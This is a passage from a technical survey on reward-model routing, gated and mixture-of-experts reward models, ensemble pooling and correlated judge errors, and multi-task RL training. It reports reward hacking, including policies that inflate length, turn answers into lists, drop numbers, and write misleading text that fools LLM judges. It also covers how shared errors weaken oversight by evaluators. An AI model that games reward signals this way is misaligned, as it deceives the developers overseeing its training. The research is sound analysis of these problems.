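| LASER | 76.3 |
| Best single model in hindsight (Qwen1.5) | 75.1 |
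| Best single model on the RewardBench leaderboard (Zephyr) | 74.9 |
| At random for each batch | 74.7 |
| Classifier trained on RewardBench | 74.6 |
| All four, with scores averaged | 73.7 |

LASER kept its lead over Zephyr across five repeat runs, with standard deviations below 0.3 points on each test. The classifier, trained on fewer than 3,000 examples from a different set of prompts, did no better than random choice.

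On chat prompts, GPT-4o preferred the LASER policy to the one trained with Zephyr 56.3% of the time. The router had learned to make sensible choices, such as using Qwen for about half of the maths prompts and other models for creative writing. However, Nguyen and colleagues had first sorted these prompts with a classifier so that each batch contained only one category, so LASER still needed category labels to learn which reward model suited each category.

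### How BayesianRouter works

Wu and Lu object that a batch can contain prompts that need different reward models. They found that LinUCB often settled on one model after a few batches, and they note that LASER starts without information about the models' strengths. Their method, BayesianRouter (October 2025), chooses a reward model for each pair of answers and learns in two stages.

In the offline stage, before policy training, Wu and Lu ran every reward model in the pool on 50,402 human-labeled answer pairs and recorded which models chose the right answer. A language model with 135 million parameters reads the prompt with each answer, and the router combines the results into a vector h that describes the pair and does not depend on the order of the answers. The router also learns a vector eₙ for each reward model, and the product eₙ·h is that model's ability score on the pair.

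The router learns mainly from pairs on which the reward models disagree. If model A was right and model B was wrong, A counts as the winner. The router applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the two models' ability scores, and training raises A's score relative to B's. Pairs on which all the models are right, or all are wrong, have no winner. To learn from these pairs too, the router has a second output that predicts separately whether each model will be right. Removing this output lowered the router's accuracy by 0.6 points on each of two test sets.

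The online stage runs while the policy trains. For each reward model n, the router keeps a Gaussian distribution over a weight vector wₙ. The expected payoff from using that model on a pair is wₙ·h. The router chooses a model by Thompson sampling, which means it draws one vector from each distribution and picks the reward model whose vector gives the highest expected payoff.

Suppose the router's estimated payoff is 0.6 for model A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.5 for model B, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The router will pick B about 38% of the time, because B might be better. If more evidence reduces B's standard deviation to 0.1 and leaves its mean at 0.5, the router will pick B only 24% of the time. The router therefore keeps testing uncertain models and gradually stops using poor ones.

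The offline vector eₙ becomes the starting mean of wₙ, since multiplying either vector by h measures how well a reward model suits the pair. Wu and Lu set the starting variance at 0.02 and the variance of a single payoff at 1. In a simplified case where h is the number 1, the offline estimate then counts as much as 50 payoffs. If that estimate is 0.8 and the first 50 payoffs average 0.4, the new estimate is 0.6.

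Ability scores and online payoffs may not be on the same scale. Only differences between ability scores matter in the offline stage, while online payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Adding 2 to every ability score would fit the human labels equally well, but the router would then expect higher payoffs than any reward model could receive. It would lower its estimate of each model it used and switch to the others, regardless of their quality.

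### BayesianRouter's results

The pool had four small reward models, built on Mistral, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 0.6B. The policy started as a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. The first three columns of the table show win rates against that starting model, as judged by GPT-4. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, and Arena-Hard is a chat version of the benchmark. The last two columns show accuracy.

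| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 58.39 | 61.20 | 52.50 | 73.46 | 56.07 |
| LASER | 60.50 | 62.40 | 51.25 | 74.00 | 56.35 |
| Majority vote of all four | 60.75 | 63.40 | 53.75 | 74.22 | 56.71 |
| Best single model for each test | 61.86 | 64.80 | 56.25 | 74.53 | 57.03 |
| BayesianRouter | 63.23 | 66.20 | 58.75 | 75.66 | 57.39 |
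| Lead over best single model | +1.37 | +1.40 | +2.50 | +1.13 | +0.36 |
| Lead over majority vote | +2.48 | +2.80 | +5.00 | +1.44 | +0.68 |
| Lead over LASER | +2.73 | +3.80 | +7.50 | +1.66 | +1.04 |

BayesianRouter came first on every test, even against the best single reward model for each, which nobody would know in advance. But its leads over those models are small: two conversations on MT-Bench, seven prompts on Arena-Hard and about ten questions out of 2,809 on MMLU. Wu and Lu give no error ranges. The Llama-based reward model was the best single choice on four of the five tests, so a developer who used it throughout would have lost little.

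LASER scored below the best single model on all five tests, the opposite of what Nguyen and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Wu and Lu trained for a single pass through the prompts, while LASER's payoffs took six to eight rounds to stabilise in the original experiments.

Wu and Lu also checked how often each router led to a correct label. They replayed 2,939 human-labelled pairs from RewardBench 2 as if the policy had just written them.

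| Method | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.48% |
| LASER | 85.54% |
| BayesianRouter, online stage only | 85.68% |
| Best single model | 87.65% |
| BayesianRouter, offline stage only | 87.92% |
| BayesianRouter, both stages | 88.23% |

Adding the online stage to the offline one corrected only about nine more labels, and the full router beat the best single model by about 17. All of these figures make the methods look better than they are, because Wu and Lu removed the pairs that every reward model got wrong, and routing cannot help with those.

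The offline stage was far more useful on data similar to its training data. On a test set from one of its training collections, it scored 90.3%, compared with 81.4% for the best single model. On RewardBench 2, it led by only 0.3 points, and in four of the five domains at least one single model beat it. In maths, for example, the Qwen-based reward model scored 90.1% and the router 86.8%. A fixed table that assigned each domain to its best reward model would have done better in those four domains, but a developer would need labelled examples from each domain to write it.

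Wu and Lu tested the method only with online DPO, in which the policy writes new answers and a reward model picks the better of two. PPO and GRPO also use the size of the score. If different reward models scored the answers in one GRPO group, GRPO would treat differences in their scales as differences in quality. A router for GRPO would have to choose one reward model for the whole group or put the scores on a common scale. On GSM8K and MMLU, a program could check the final answer against the known one without a learned reward model, so the chat results are more relevant to choosing between learned reward models.

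### What the router learns from

LASER and BayesianRouter both learn from the policy's DPO loss, and the chosen reward model supplies the labels for that loss. Neither method gets feedback during training on whether the chosen reward model was right, so the router could learn to choose one that lowers the loss without improving the answers.

The DPO loss depends on which answer a reward model prefers, not on how high its scores are, so a lenient model gains no advantage. The router instead favours reward models that agree with the policy. Suppose the policy has moved towards answer a, so that the difference inside the DPO formula is 1 in a's favour. The loss is 0.31 for a reward model that prefers a and 1.31 for one that prefers b. The router therefore gives more credit to the model that prefers a, even if b is the better answer.

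LASER measures the loss after the policy has trained on the batch, so it also favours reward models whose preferences are easy to learn. A reward model that always chose the longer answer might score well.

Nguyen and colleagues recognise part of the problem, warning that the router may wrongly favour a reward model built on the same base model as the policy, since language models tend to rate their own writing more highly. One of their extra experiments used Qwen2.5 32B as the policy and included a judge built on the same model in the pool. LASER still beat the best single model, winning 54.4% of comparisons, but the win rate does not show whether the router overused that judge.

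On RewardBench, the reward models that a trained router chose agreed with the human labels more often than any single model did. When random noise was added to the scores, LASER lost only 0.55 points of accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 1.6 points for a method that used the reward models in a fixed order. But random noise has no consistent direction for a policy to exploit, so the noise test does not measure the danger of a biased reward model.

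Teaching the router with known answers lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 73.9% in an experiment that replaced the loss with the difference in correctness between the preferred and rejected answers. Correctness may be too coarse a signal, because it is the same for both answers in many pairs.

Wu and Lu subtract each pair's loss from the batch average and rescale the result using past payoffs. This stops hard batches and extreme losses from distorting the estimates, but choosing a reward model that agrees with the policy still raises the payoff. They also compared the chosen reward model's loss with the average loss under all four reward models, which removes the effect of a difficult pair. With no offline stage, this raised the share of correct labels from 85.7% to 87.7%. But it requires running every reward model, which removes much of the benefit of routing.

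BayesianRouter's best protection against drift is its offline stage, which uses human labels to set the router's priors. This protection weakens as online rewards accumulate. A fixed router avoids drift but cannot correct a bad initial choice.

### Gates inside one reward model

A single reward model can also weight qualities differently depending on the prompt. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes one such model, ArmoRM, built on Llama 3 8B. It gives each answer 19 scores for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network called a gate uses the prompt to produce 19 weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final reward is the weighted sum of the scores.

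Setting the weights for each prompt addresses the problem with fixed weights on helpfulness and harmlessness. With the scores from the earlier example, if the gate gives harmlessness a weight of 0.8 on the dangerous request, refusing scores 0.82 and answering scores 0.20. On "How to kill the lights", the gate could lower the weight to 0.1, and a useful answer would score 0.97 and a refusal 0.19. The gate has to classify the prompt, so it can make the same mistakes as any other router.

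Wang and colleagues trained the model in two steps. They first fitted the 19 scores to ratings from eight datasets, then froze that part and trained the gate on pairs from ten datasets. Most of the scores rose with an answer's length, so they corrected each one:

corrected score = score − λ × verbosity score

They chose λ separately for each quality so that the corrected score did not correlate with verbosity on a reference dataset. The correction may be less exact on other kinds of answers.

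ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the original RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters. Its largest gains were on difficult chat and reasoning, but its score on easy chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. ArmoRM also learned from extra data, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the gate. Wang and colleagues did not report training a policy against it.

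*reward-lens* (2026) traced how ArmoRM's preferences form from layer to layer and found more variation between pairs than in a Skywork model with a single score. A gate would produce such variation, but two models are too few to rule out other causes.

### Mixture-of-experts reward models

Later designs give the gate several trained components, called experts, to choose from or combine. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) uses several reward functions and averages their predicted probabilities:

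P(a preferred to b) = Σ wₖ(prompt) × sigmoid(rₖ(a) − rₖ(b))

Here wₖ is the gate's weight on expert k. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and one scores a higher by 4 while the other scores b higher by 1. The formula gives a 63% chance that a is preferred. Averaging the score differences first would give 82%, so the formula reduces the influence of one extreme score. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses a similar gate for conflicting preferences, but over sequences of states and actions instead of text.

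The gains on benchmarks are modest. *MiCRo* (2025), which routes between several preference scores according to context, averaged 88.7% on RewardBench with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 87.4% for a single reward model of the same size. As with ArmoRM, scores rose on difficult chat, from 69.3% to 75.4%, and fell slightly on easy chat. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) still listed the choice between mixtures of experts and ordinary Bradley-Terry models as an open question.

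Quan found a larger gain on the narrow task of role-play. Separate expert models judged six skills, such as empathy and conversational sense, and a small network combined their outputs. Accuracy rose from 56% to a peak of 68%.

Fewer results come from training policies. Quan reports that the full model outperformed ensembles in role-play, both when choosing among finished answers and in PPO training.

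*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) describes how a gate could make reward hacking worse. An expert may rely on a superficial feature, such as length or a stock phrase. If the gate keeps choosing that expert for certain inputs, the policy can learn to exploit it. UMM-RM's gate works on each token, so the wording of an answer can affect which experts score it. ArmoRM's gate reads only the prompt, so the policy cannot change the weights through its answer.

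Their results do not make clear how serious this danger is. They compared gated reward models with versions whose experts they had merged into one network, using a larger reward model as the measure of true quality. With six active experts, the policy trained against the gated model generally kept improving, while the one trained against the merged model peaked higher and then declined. With four, the policy trained against the merged model reached higher scores sooner and stayed fairly stable.

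The gated model with four active experts was 55.8% accurate on pairs about helpfulness, while an ordinary reward model was 44.6% accurate, which is worse than guessing. These models had just 1.1 billion parameters. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data, so it could share some of their biases.

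## Averaging several reward models, and the errors they share

A developer can have several reward models score the same quality and pool their scores, instead of routing each prompt to one model. Pooling protects against mistakes that only some of the models make, but it does little about mistakes they all make, and language models share many mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven companies in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* and found that they were equivalent to about two independent judges.

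### Pooling rules

The simplest rule is to average the scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared the mean with two more cautious rules. One uses only the lowest score. The other subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

pooled score = mean − λ × variance of the scores

The developer chooses λ, the size of the penalty. The table shows invented scores from three reward models for three answers to the same prompt, with λ set to 0.5.

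| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.50 |
| Fools model 1 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.70 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Fools all three | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.50 | 2.40 | 2.50 |

The mean ranks the answer that only model 1 overrates above the sound one, because model 1's score of 4.0 outweighs the two low scores from the other models. The minimum and the penalty both rank the sound answer higher. But the answer that all three models overrate ranks first under every rule.

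Taking the lowest of the three scores can also penalize a good answer, because one model's mistaken low score overrides the correct scores from the other two.

The models' scores also have to be comparable. Bradley-Terry training lets each model add its own constant to all its scores on a prompt, so model 1 might score every answer here 5 points lower. The mean would still rank the answers in the same order. But model 1 would now supply the minimum every time, so the answer it overrates would rank first by minimum score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevented this by adding a term to the reward model's loss that penalises the square of the sum of the two scores in each training pair, which keeps the scores centred near zero.

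### Cautious pooling with noisy labels

Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues measured true quality with a large "gold" reward model, which had 7 billion parameters. They trained much smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters, on the gold model's choices on 46,000 prompts. Each ensemble had five reward models that started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which determined the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples.

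Human annotators often disagree about a quarter of the time or more, so the team ran a second version of the experiment with 25% of the labels flipped. In both versions, they optimised a policy of 1.4 billion parameters in two ways:

- Best-of-n sampling. With up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single reward model. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the mean but not under the minimum or the penalty.
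- PPO. The minimum and the penalty reduced the decline in the gold score but did not prevent it on their own. Adding a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, prevented it at no noticeable cost. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement.

The variance between the five models helps to explain the difference. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times during PPO training on the mean, but only about 20% with the disagreement penalty. The policy trained on the mean was evidently finding answers that some of the models overrated. Adding a fifth model to an ensemble of four improved the results only a little.

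Coste and colleagues conclude that cautious pooling practically eliminates overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. However, the noise in their labels was mild, because random flips do not favour any particular type of answer. If annotators tended to prefer long answers, every reward model trained on their labels would learn that preference, and no pooling rule would remove it.

### Why the pretraining seed matters

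Eisenstein and colleagues at Google used human preference data and found problems that were harder to fix. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the initial weights and which part of the pretraining text each model saw. The team then fine-tuned each model five times per task, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

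This let them compare two kinds of five-member ensemble. In a "finetune ensemble", the members start from the same pretrained model. In a "pretrain ensemble", each member starts from a different one.

The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. On Reddit summaries, for example, the largest averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.88 on average. Other models with the same pretraining scored them 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Reward models built from the same pretrained model therefore share some errors that models with different pretraining do not.

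The next table shows how often the selected answer beat one from the supervised model, according to a larger reward model. Each reward model used for selection had 3 billion parameters.

| Selected by | Pooling rule | Summaries, best of 64 | Helpful chat, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | – | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Finetune ensemble | Mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | Mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
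| Pretrain ensemble | Mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretrain ensemble | Minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the smaller ones, so it could share some of their errors. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. Its judgments also favored both kinds of ensemble over single models. The advantage of pretrain over finetune ensembles was statistically significant for summaries but not for chat.

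In reinforcement learning, pretraining the reward models separately helped most when they were small. On the chat task with a weak KL penalty, policies trained with the smallest reward models scored −0.35 with a single model, 0.04 with a finetune ensemble and 1.22 with a pretrain ensemble. With the largest reward models, they scored 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55. Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and methods that need less, such as averaging weights or sharing most of one network, lose the diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

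### Tricks that every member rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues examined what the policies had learned and found five kinds of reward hacking that survived even in pretrain ensembles:

- On the chat task, about half of the answers became lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that these summaries copied from the original post also doubled.
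- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became very short.
- The news summaries also left out numbers, which gave them fewer facts to get wrong.

Policies trained on individual reward models in the ensemble showed the same tendencies. In the chat data, lists were about as common among rejected answers as among preferred ones, so the labels did not obviously favour lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can move far from the training data, to answers on which all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

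### How much averaging can remove

In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026), Afrin and Shihab set out the mathematics. Suppose J reward models score an answer, and each score is the true quality plus an error. Every model's error has variance s², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ.

The variance of the sum of the errors contains J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρs². Dividing by J² gives the variance of the mean error:

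s² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρ. Averaging J independent models would leave a variance of s²/J, so the ensemble is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 5/3.4, or 1.47. However many models the developer adds, the number never passes 1/ρ, which is 1.67 in this case.

| Correlation | 2 models | 5 models | 20 models | Limit |
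|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 5.00 | 20.00 | None |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Averaging two reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 reduces error variance as much as averaging an unlimited number whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. The formula behind this comparison comes from survey statistics, where it measures how much information a survey loses when its respondents resemble one another.

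### What disagreement cannot reveal

Disagreement between reward models seems like a natural warning sign, but it measures only the errors they don't share. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part c and an individual part u. Then:

variance of the mean error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Here, disagreement is the variance of the J scores for one answer. The shared part of the error doesn't affect this variance, because it shifts every score by the same amount and leaves the gaps between them unchanged.

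If five models each have s² = 1 and their errors are independent, the expected disagreement is 0.80 and the variance of the mean error is 0.20. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the expected disagreement falls to 0.08, but the variance of the mean error rises to 0.92. A developer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability would therefore trust the ensemble with the much less reliable average.

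Without further assumptions, no analysis of the scores can separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the reward models share. If five reward models all score an answer 3, its true quality could be 3 with no errors, or 1 with a shared error of 2. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, subtracting an amount from the shared error and adding it to the true quality leaves every score unchanged.

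The disagreement penalty of Coste and colleagues has the same limitation. It can stop a policy from exploiting one faulty model, but it does not penalise a long summary that all the models overrate.

### Why more searching is riskier

Choosing the answer with the highest pooled score favours answers with positive errors, and more candidates give more chances for a large one. If the policy writes K answers, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected amount by which the pooled score overstates the chosen answer's quality is at most

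b + √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The term b is an average offset that applies to every answer to the prompt, so it does not affect which one wins. For normally distributed errors, v is the variance of the mean error. The expected loss of quality compared with the best of the K answers is at most twice the square-root term.

Going from 4 candidates to 64 multiplies the square-root term by √3, an increase of 73%. For five models with s² = 1 and a correlation of 0.6, v is 0.68 and the term rises from 1.37 to 2.38. With five independent models, the term would be only 1.29 at 64 candidates.

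These are upper limits, and actual losses can be much smaller. They may partly explain why the two 2023 experiments disagreed about the mean. Coste and colleagues searched up to 12,500 answers and Eisenstein and colleagues at most 64, a difference that raises the square-root term by about half. The experiments also used different labels and models.

The result requires that extreme errors be no more common than under a bell curve. It also covers a search that adapts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero given what the search has found. Reinforcement learning can violate this condition, because training moves the policy towards answers that the reward models overrate. The bound is therefore more useful for best-of-n sampling than as a guarantee for a trained policy.

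### An outside anchor

To measure shared error, a developer needs evidence of quality from outside the ensemble, which Afrin and Shihab call an anchor. A verifier is a good anchor when it can check the quality that matters. For example, if five reward models all give a maths solution a score of 3 but the verifier finds that the answer is wrong, the developer can see the error the models share.

Another reward model is a weaker anchor because it makes its own errors. If it scores an answer 2 points too low, every member of the ensemble appears to score that answer 2 points too high. Random errors in the anchor therefore look like errors that the ensemble shares. In one simulation, the variance of the ensemble's mean error was 0.625, but measuring it against an anchor with an error variance of 1 gave 1.626.

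Two anchors can remove this effect if their errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. A verifier and a held-out reward model are more likely to meet this condition than two similar language models. The method measures the ensemble's error against each anchor and takes the covariance of the two results, so the anchors' separate errors average out. In the simulation, this gave 0.623.

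### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab tested these ideas on five small reward models from three families: three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral. They used a Llama reward model as the anchor. By this measure, an ensemble of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent models. The true figure could be higher, because the method counts the Llama model's own errors as shared errors.

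Averaging four reward models instead of using one reduced how much the score overstated the quality of the top-scoring answer out of 32, from 1.19 to 0.80 for one policy and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another. The gap in quality between that answer and the best available one shrank by about half as much, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45.

A second audit used a verifier as the standard for correctness. A language model with 360 million parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 320 grade-school maths problems, and 120 of the problems formed the test set. The table shows how often the selected answer was correct.

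| Selection method | Test problems with a correct choice |
|---|---|
| Best single reward model, chosen without the test data | 7.5% |
| Mean of all five | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |

The mean and the minimum differ by a single problem, and no pooling rule was reliably better than the mean. Afrin and Shihab found that the ensemble of all five models scored 2.8 percentage points higher than the average single model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

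On about 37% of the test problems, at least one of the 32 answers was correct. A program with access to the results would have picked a correct answer on all of those problems, while the mean of five reward models picked one on little more than a quarter of them. The comparison favours the program because it selects answers by correctness, which is also how the selections are scored, but it shows that averaging achieved far less than a direct check. The policy was very weak, with only 3% of its answers correct, so the figures may not carry over to stronger models.

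Learned anchors were unreliable outside maths. Two reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral, had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the maths answers but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Developers could reach opposite conclusions about an ensemble depending on which of the two models they used as the anchor.

Afrin and Shihab also derived a formula that uses a sample of checked answers to calculate a guaranteed limit on the error. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the range of possible scores. They estimate that a useful limit would require about 100,000 pairs.

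### The DPO pilot

Disagreement between reward models might help a developer choose training prompts, even if it cannot reveal the errors the models share. Afrin and Shihab tested this by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, using either prompts on which the reward models disagreed or prompts chosen at random. In both cases, they used the ensemble's mean score to label the data.

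A held-out judge scored the policies trained on high-disagreement prompts higher in all three training seeds, by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The average gain was 0.023 (95% interval −0.023 to 0.069). The statistical test gave a two-sided p-value of 0.25, the lowest it can give with three seeds, so the pilot was too small to show a benefit by that test, however consistent the results. The results don't rule out a useful benefit.

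### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Reward models and judges are usually built from language models, so if language models make similar errors, reward models and judges may too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On another, with 349 models, the corresponding figures were 42% and 13%.

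Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would agree on them more often than chance. But Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after accounting for shared companies and architectures. Choosing more accurate judges may therefore make a panel less diverse. Kim and colleagues report that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel, Struber and colleagues, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy and takes account of the probabilities that models give to each option.

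Shared errors also distort scores. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the judging model overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

Kohli measured the effect on a panel of nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. The panel voted on 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI they choose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench the better of two answers. For the first three datasets, the correct label was the majority choice of 100 people.

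| Dataset | Average error correlation | Effective judges | Panel accuracy | Best judge | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel never clearly beat its best member, although a developer would need labelled data to identify that member. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 MNLI items, they were wrong on 9.1% of them. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

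Some of the answers counted as errors are reasonable, because the questions are ambiguous. But even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones.

Picking judges from different companies did not help. With one judge per company, the effective number on MNLI fell to 1.93, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the full panel's effective number to 1.94. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from the votes themselves, recovered at most 11% of the gap between actual and expected accuracy.

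The questions were fixed and had only a few possible labels, so the correlations could be different for long answers from a policy in training. Liu and colleagues' policies learned to write misleading text that fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, which is a reason not to expect low correlations there.

### Choosing a second evaluator

A second evaluator can be worth adding even if it is less accurate than the first. Suppose a reward model's error variance is 1. Averaging it with an equally accurate near-copy, where the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, reduces the variance only to 0.95. Averaging it instead with an evaluator whose errors are independent but have twice the variance reduces it to 0.75. Giving this noisier evaluator half the weight of the first reduces the variance further, to 0.67.

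It is hard to get independent errors by adding another language model. Using a model from a different pretraining run helps more than changing the fine-tuning seed, but using one from a different company does little to guarantee independence. A developer can check for shared errors by labelling a sample of the policy's own answers and measuring how often the evaluators are wrong on the same items. Kohli's estimates settled after about 200 items. Reducing the correlation among the nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise the effective number of independent judges from 2.2 to 3.5. Adding more judges that are equally correlated could not raise it above about 2.6, however many were added.

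Where one exists, an evaluator that works differently from a reward model is the better choice. A program that compares a result with the known answer is not affected by tidy steps or confident wording, so it is unlikely to share a reward model's errors. It can also be used to reject any response that fails the check, however high the reward models' combined score.

Simple programs can detect tricks that an ensemble misses. Eisenstein and colleagues used a text pattern to detect the lists, and tracked the other tricks by measuring length, copied text and the use of numbers. A developer who has noticed such a trick can add a similar check to training.

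## Training on tasks separately and combining the results

Tasks trained together compete to change the same weights, even when their rewards are accurate. Developers can avoid some of this competition by training a separate policy for each task or reward and then combining the policies. Several recipes published in 2026 do this, but there is little evidence that it works better than training on all the tasks at once. In one controlled comparison, it did slightly better. Another found that simpler ways of combining the policies worked better than the method most of these recipes use.

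### Unequal gradients

In mixed training, each update follows the average of the tasks' gradients, so a task with a large gradient has more influence than a task with a small one. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, measured how large the differences are. The team, at Meta, used GRPO to train three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on two sets of tasks:

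- Mixed domains: contest programming, competition maths (MATH), questions about financial tables (FinQA), and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic.
- Maths only: the hard problems of DeepScaleR, the somewhat easier ones of MATH, and basic arithmetic.

Each task had an equal chance of being sampled, so the differences in gradient size did not come from the amount of data. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared length of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient. In the maths set, the squared length for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the other tasks. The arithmetic gradient was therefore up to about 5.7 times as long (the square root of 33), and arithmetic trained as if its learning rate were higher by the same factor. If two gradients are at right angles and one is 5.7 times as long as the other, their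 average points only about 10 degrees away from the longer one.

This would do little harm if the policy also learned the most from the tasks with the largest gradients. Wu and colleagues checked by measuring how fast the training reward rose at three points in each run. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the smallest gains of the three maths tasks in the second half of training, when the policy had little left to learn about it.

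They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, with a minimum share of 10% for each task. Average test accuracy fell in five of six comparisons, by 0.4 to 3.7 points, and rose by 0.9 points in the sixth. In the worst case, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 99.2% to 99.6% while accuracy on DeepScaleR fell from 41.4% to 34.2%.

This experiment made the imbalance larger, so it shows that favouring tasks with large gradients does not help. It does not show how much a developer would gain by correcting the imbalance, which Wu and colleagues leave to future work. They found that larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but advantages of the same size produced much larger gradients on FinQA than on MATH. Training rewards and text length did not explain the differences between tasks either. Normalising the rewards, as GDPO does, is therefore not a reliable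 way to equalise gradients across tasks. Hand-set gradient weights like CGPO's could equalise them if the developer measured the gradients first.

### Mixing tasks or training on them in turn

Changing the amount of data for each task does not remove competition between tasks. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports training Qwen 2.5 7B on maths and chat together in ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 9:1. The mixed policies consistently did worse than the best specialist in each domain.

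Training on one domain after another also caused interference, because gains from one stage could disappear in the next. Runs that mixed the domains generally scored higher on chat but lower on maths than the sequential runs.

The order of the stages also matters. *When Domains Interact* (2026) compares all six orders for each of two sets of domains: maths, science and puzzles, and maths, science and logic. In both sets, policies trained on maths before science consistently beat those trained on science first. A developer can test every order of three domains, but eight domains have 40,320 possible orders.

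### Averaging the weights of several policies

A developer can also give each reward its own policy. Rewarded soups, a method from 2023, trains one copy of the starting model on each reward and then averages the copies' weights:

merged weights = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + … + λₙθₙ

Here θ₁ stands for all the weights of the first policy, and the λs add up to 1. If a parameter is 2.0 in the policy trained for helpfulness and 1.0 in the policy trained for brevity, equal λs set it to 1.5. The rewards don't have to share a scale during training, and the developer can try different λs afterwards without retraining.

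Nothing guarantees that the average is a good policy. Two policies that started from the same model usually remain similar enough for averaging to work, but conflicting rewards push them apart, and the point halfway between them may be poor by both standards. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, try to prevent this by merging during training as well as at the end. Their method, IterativeRS, works as follows:

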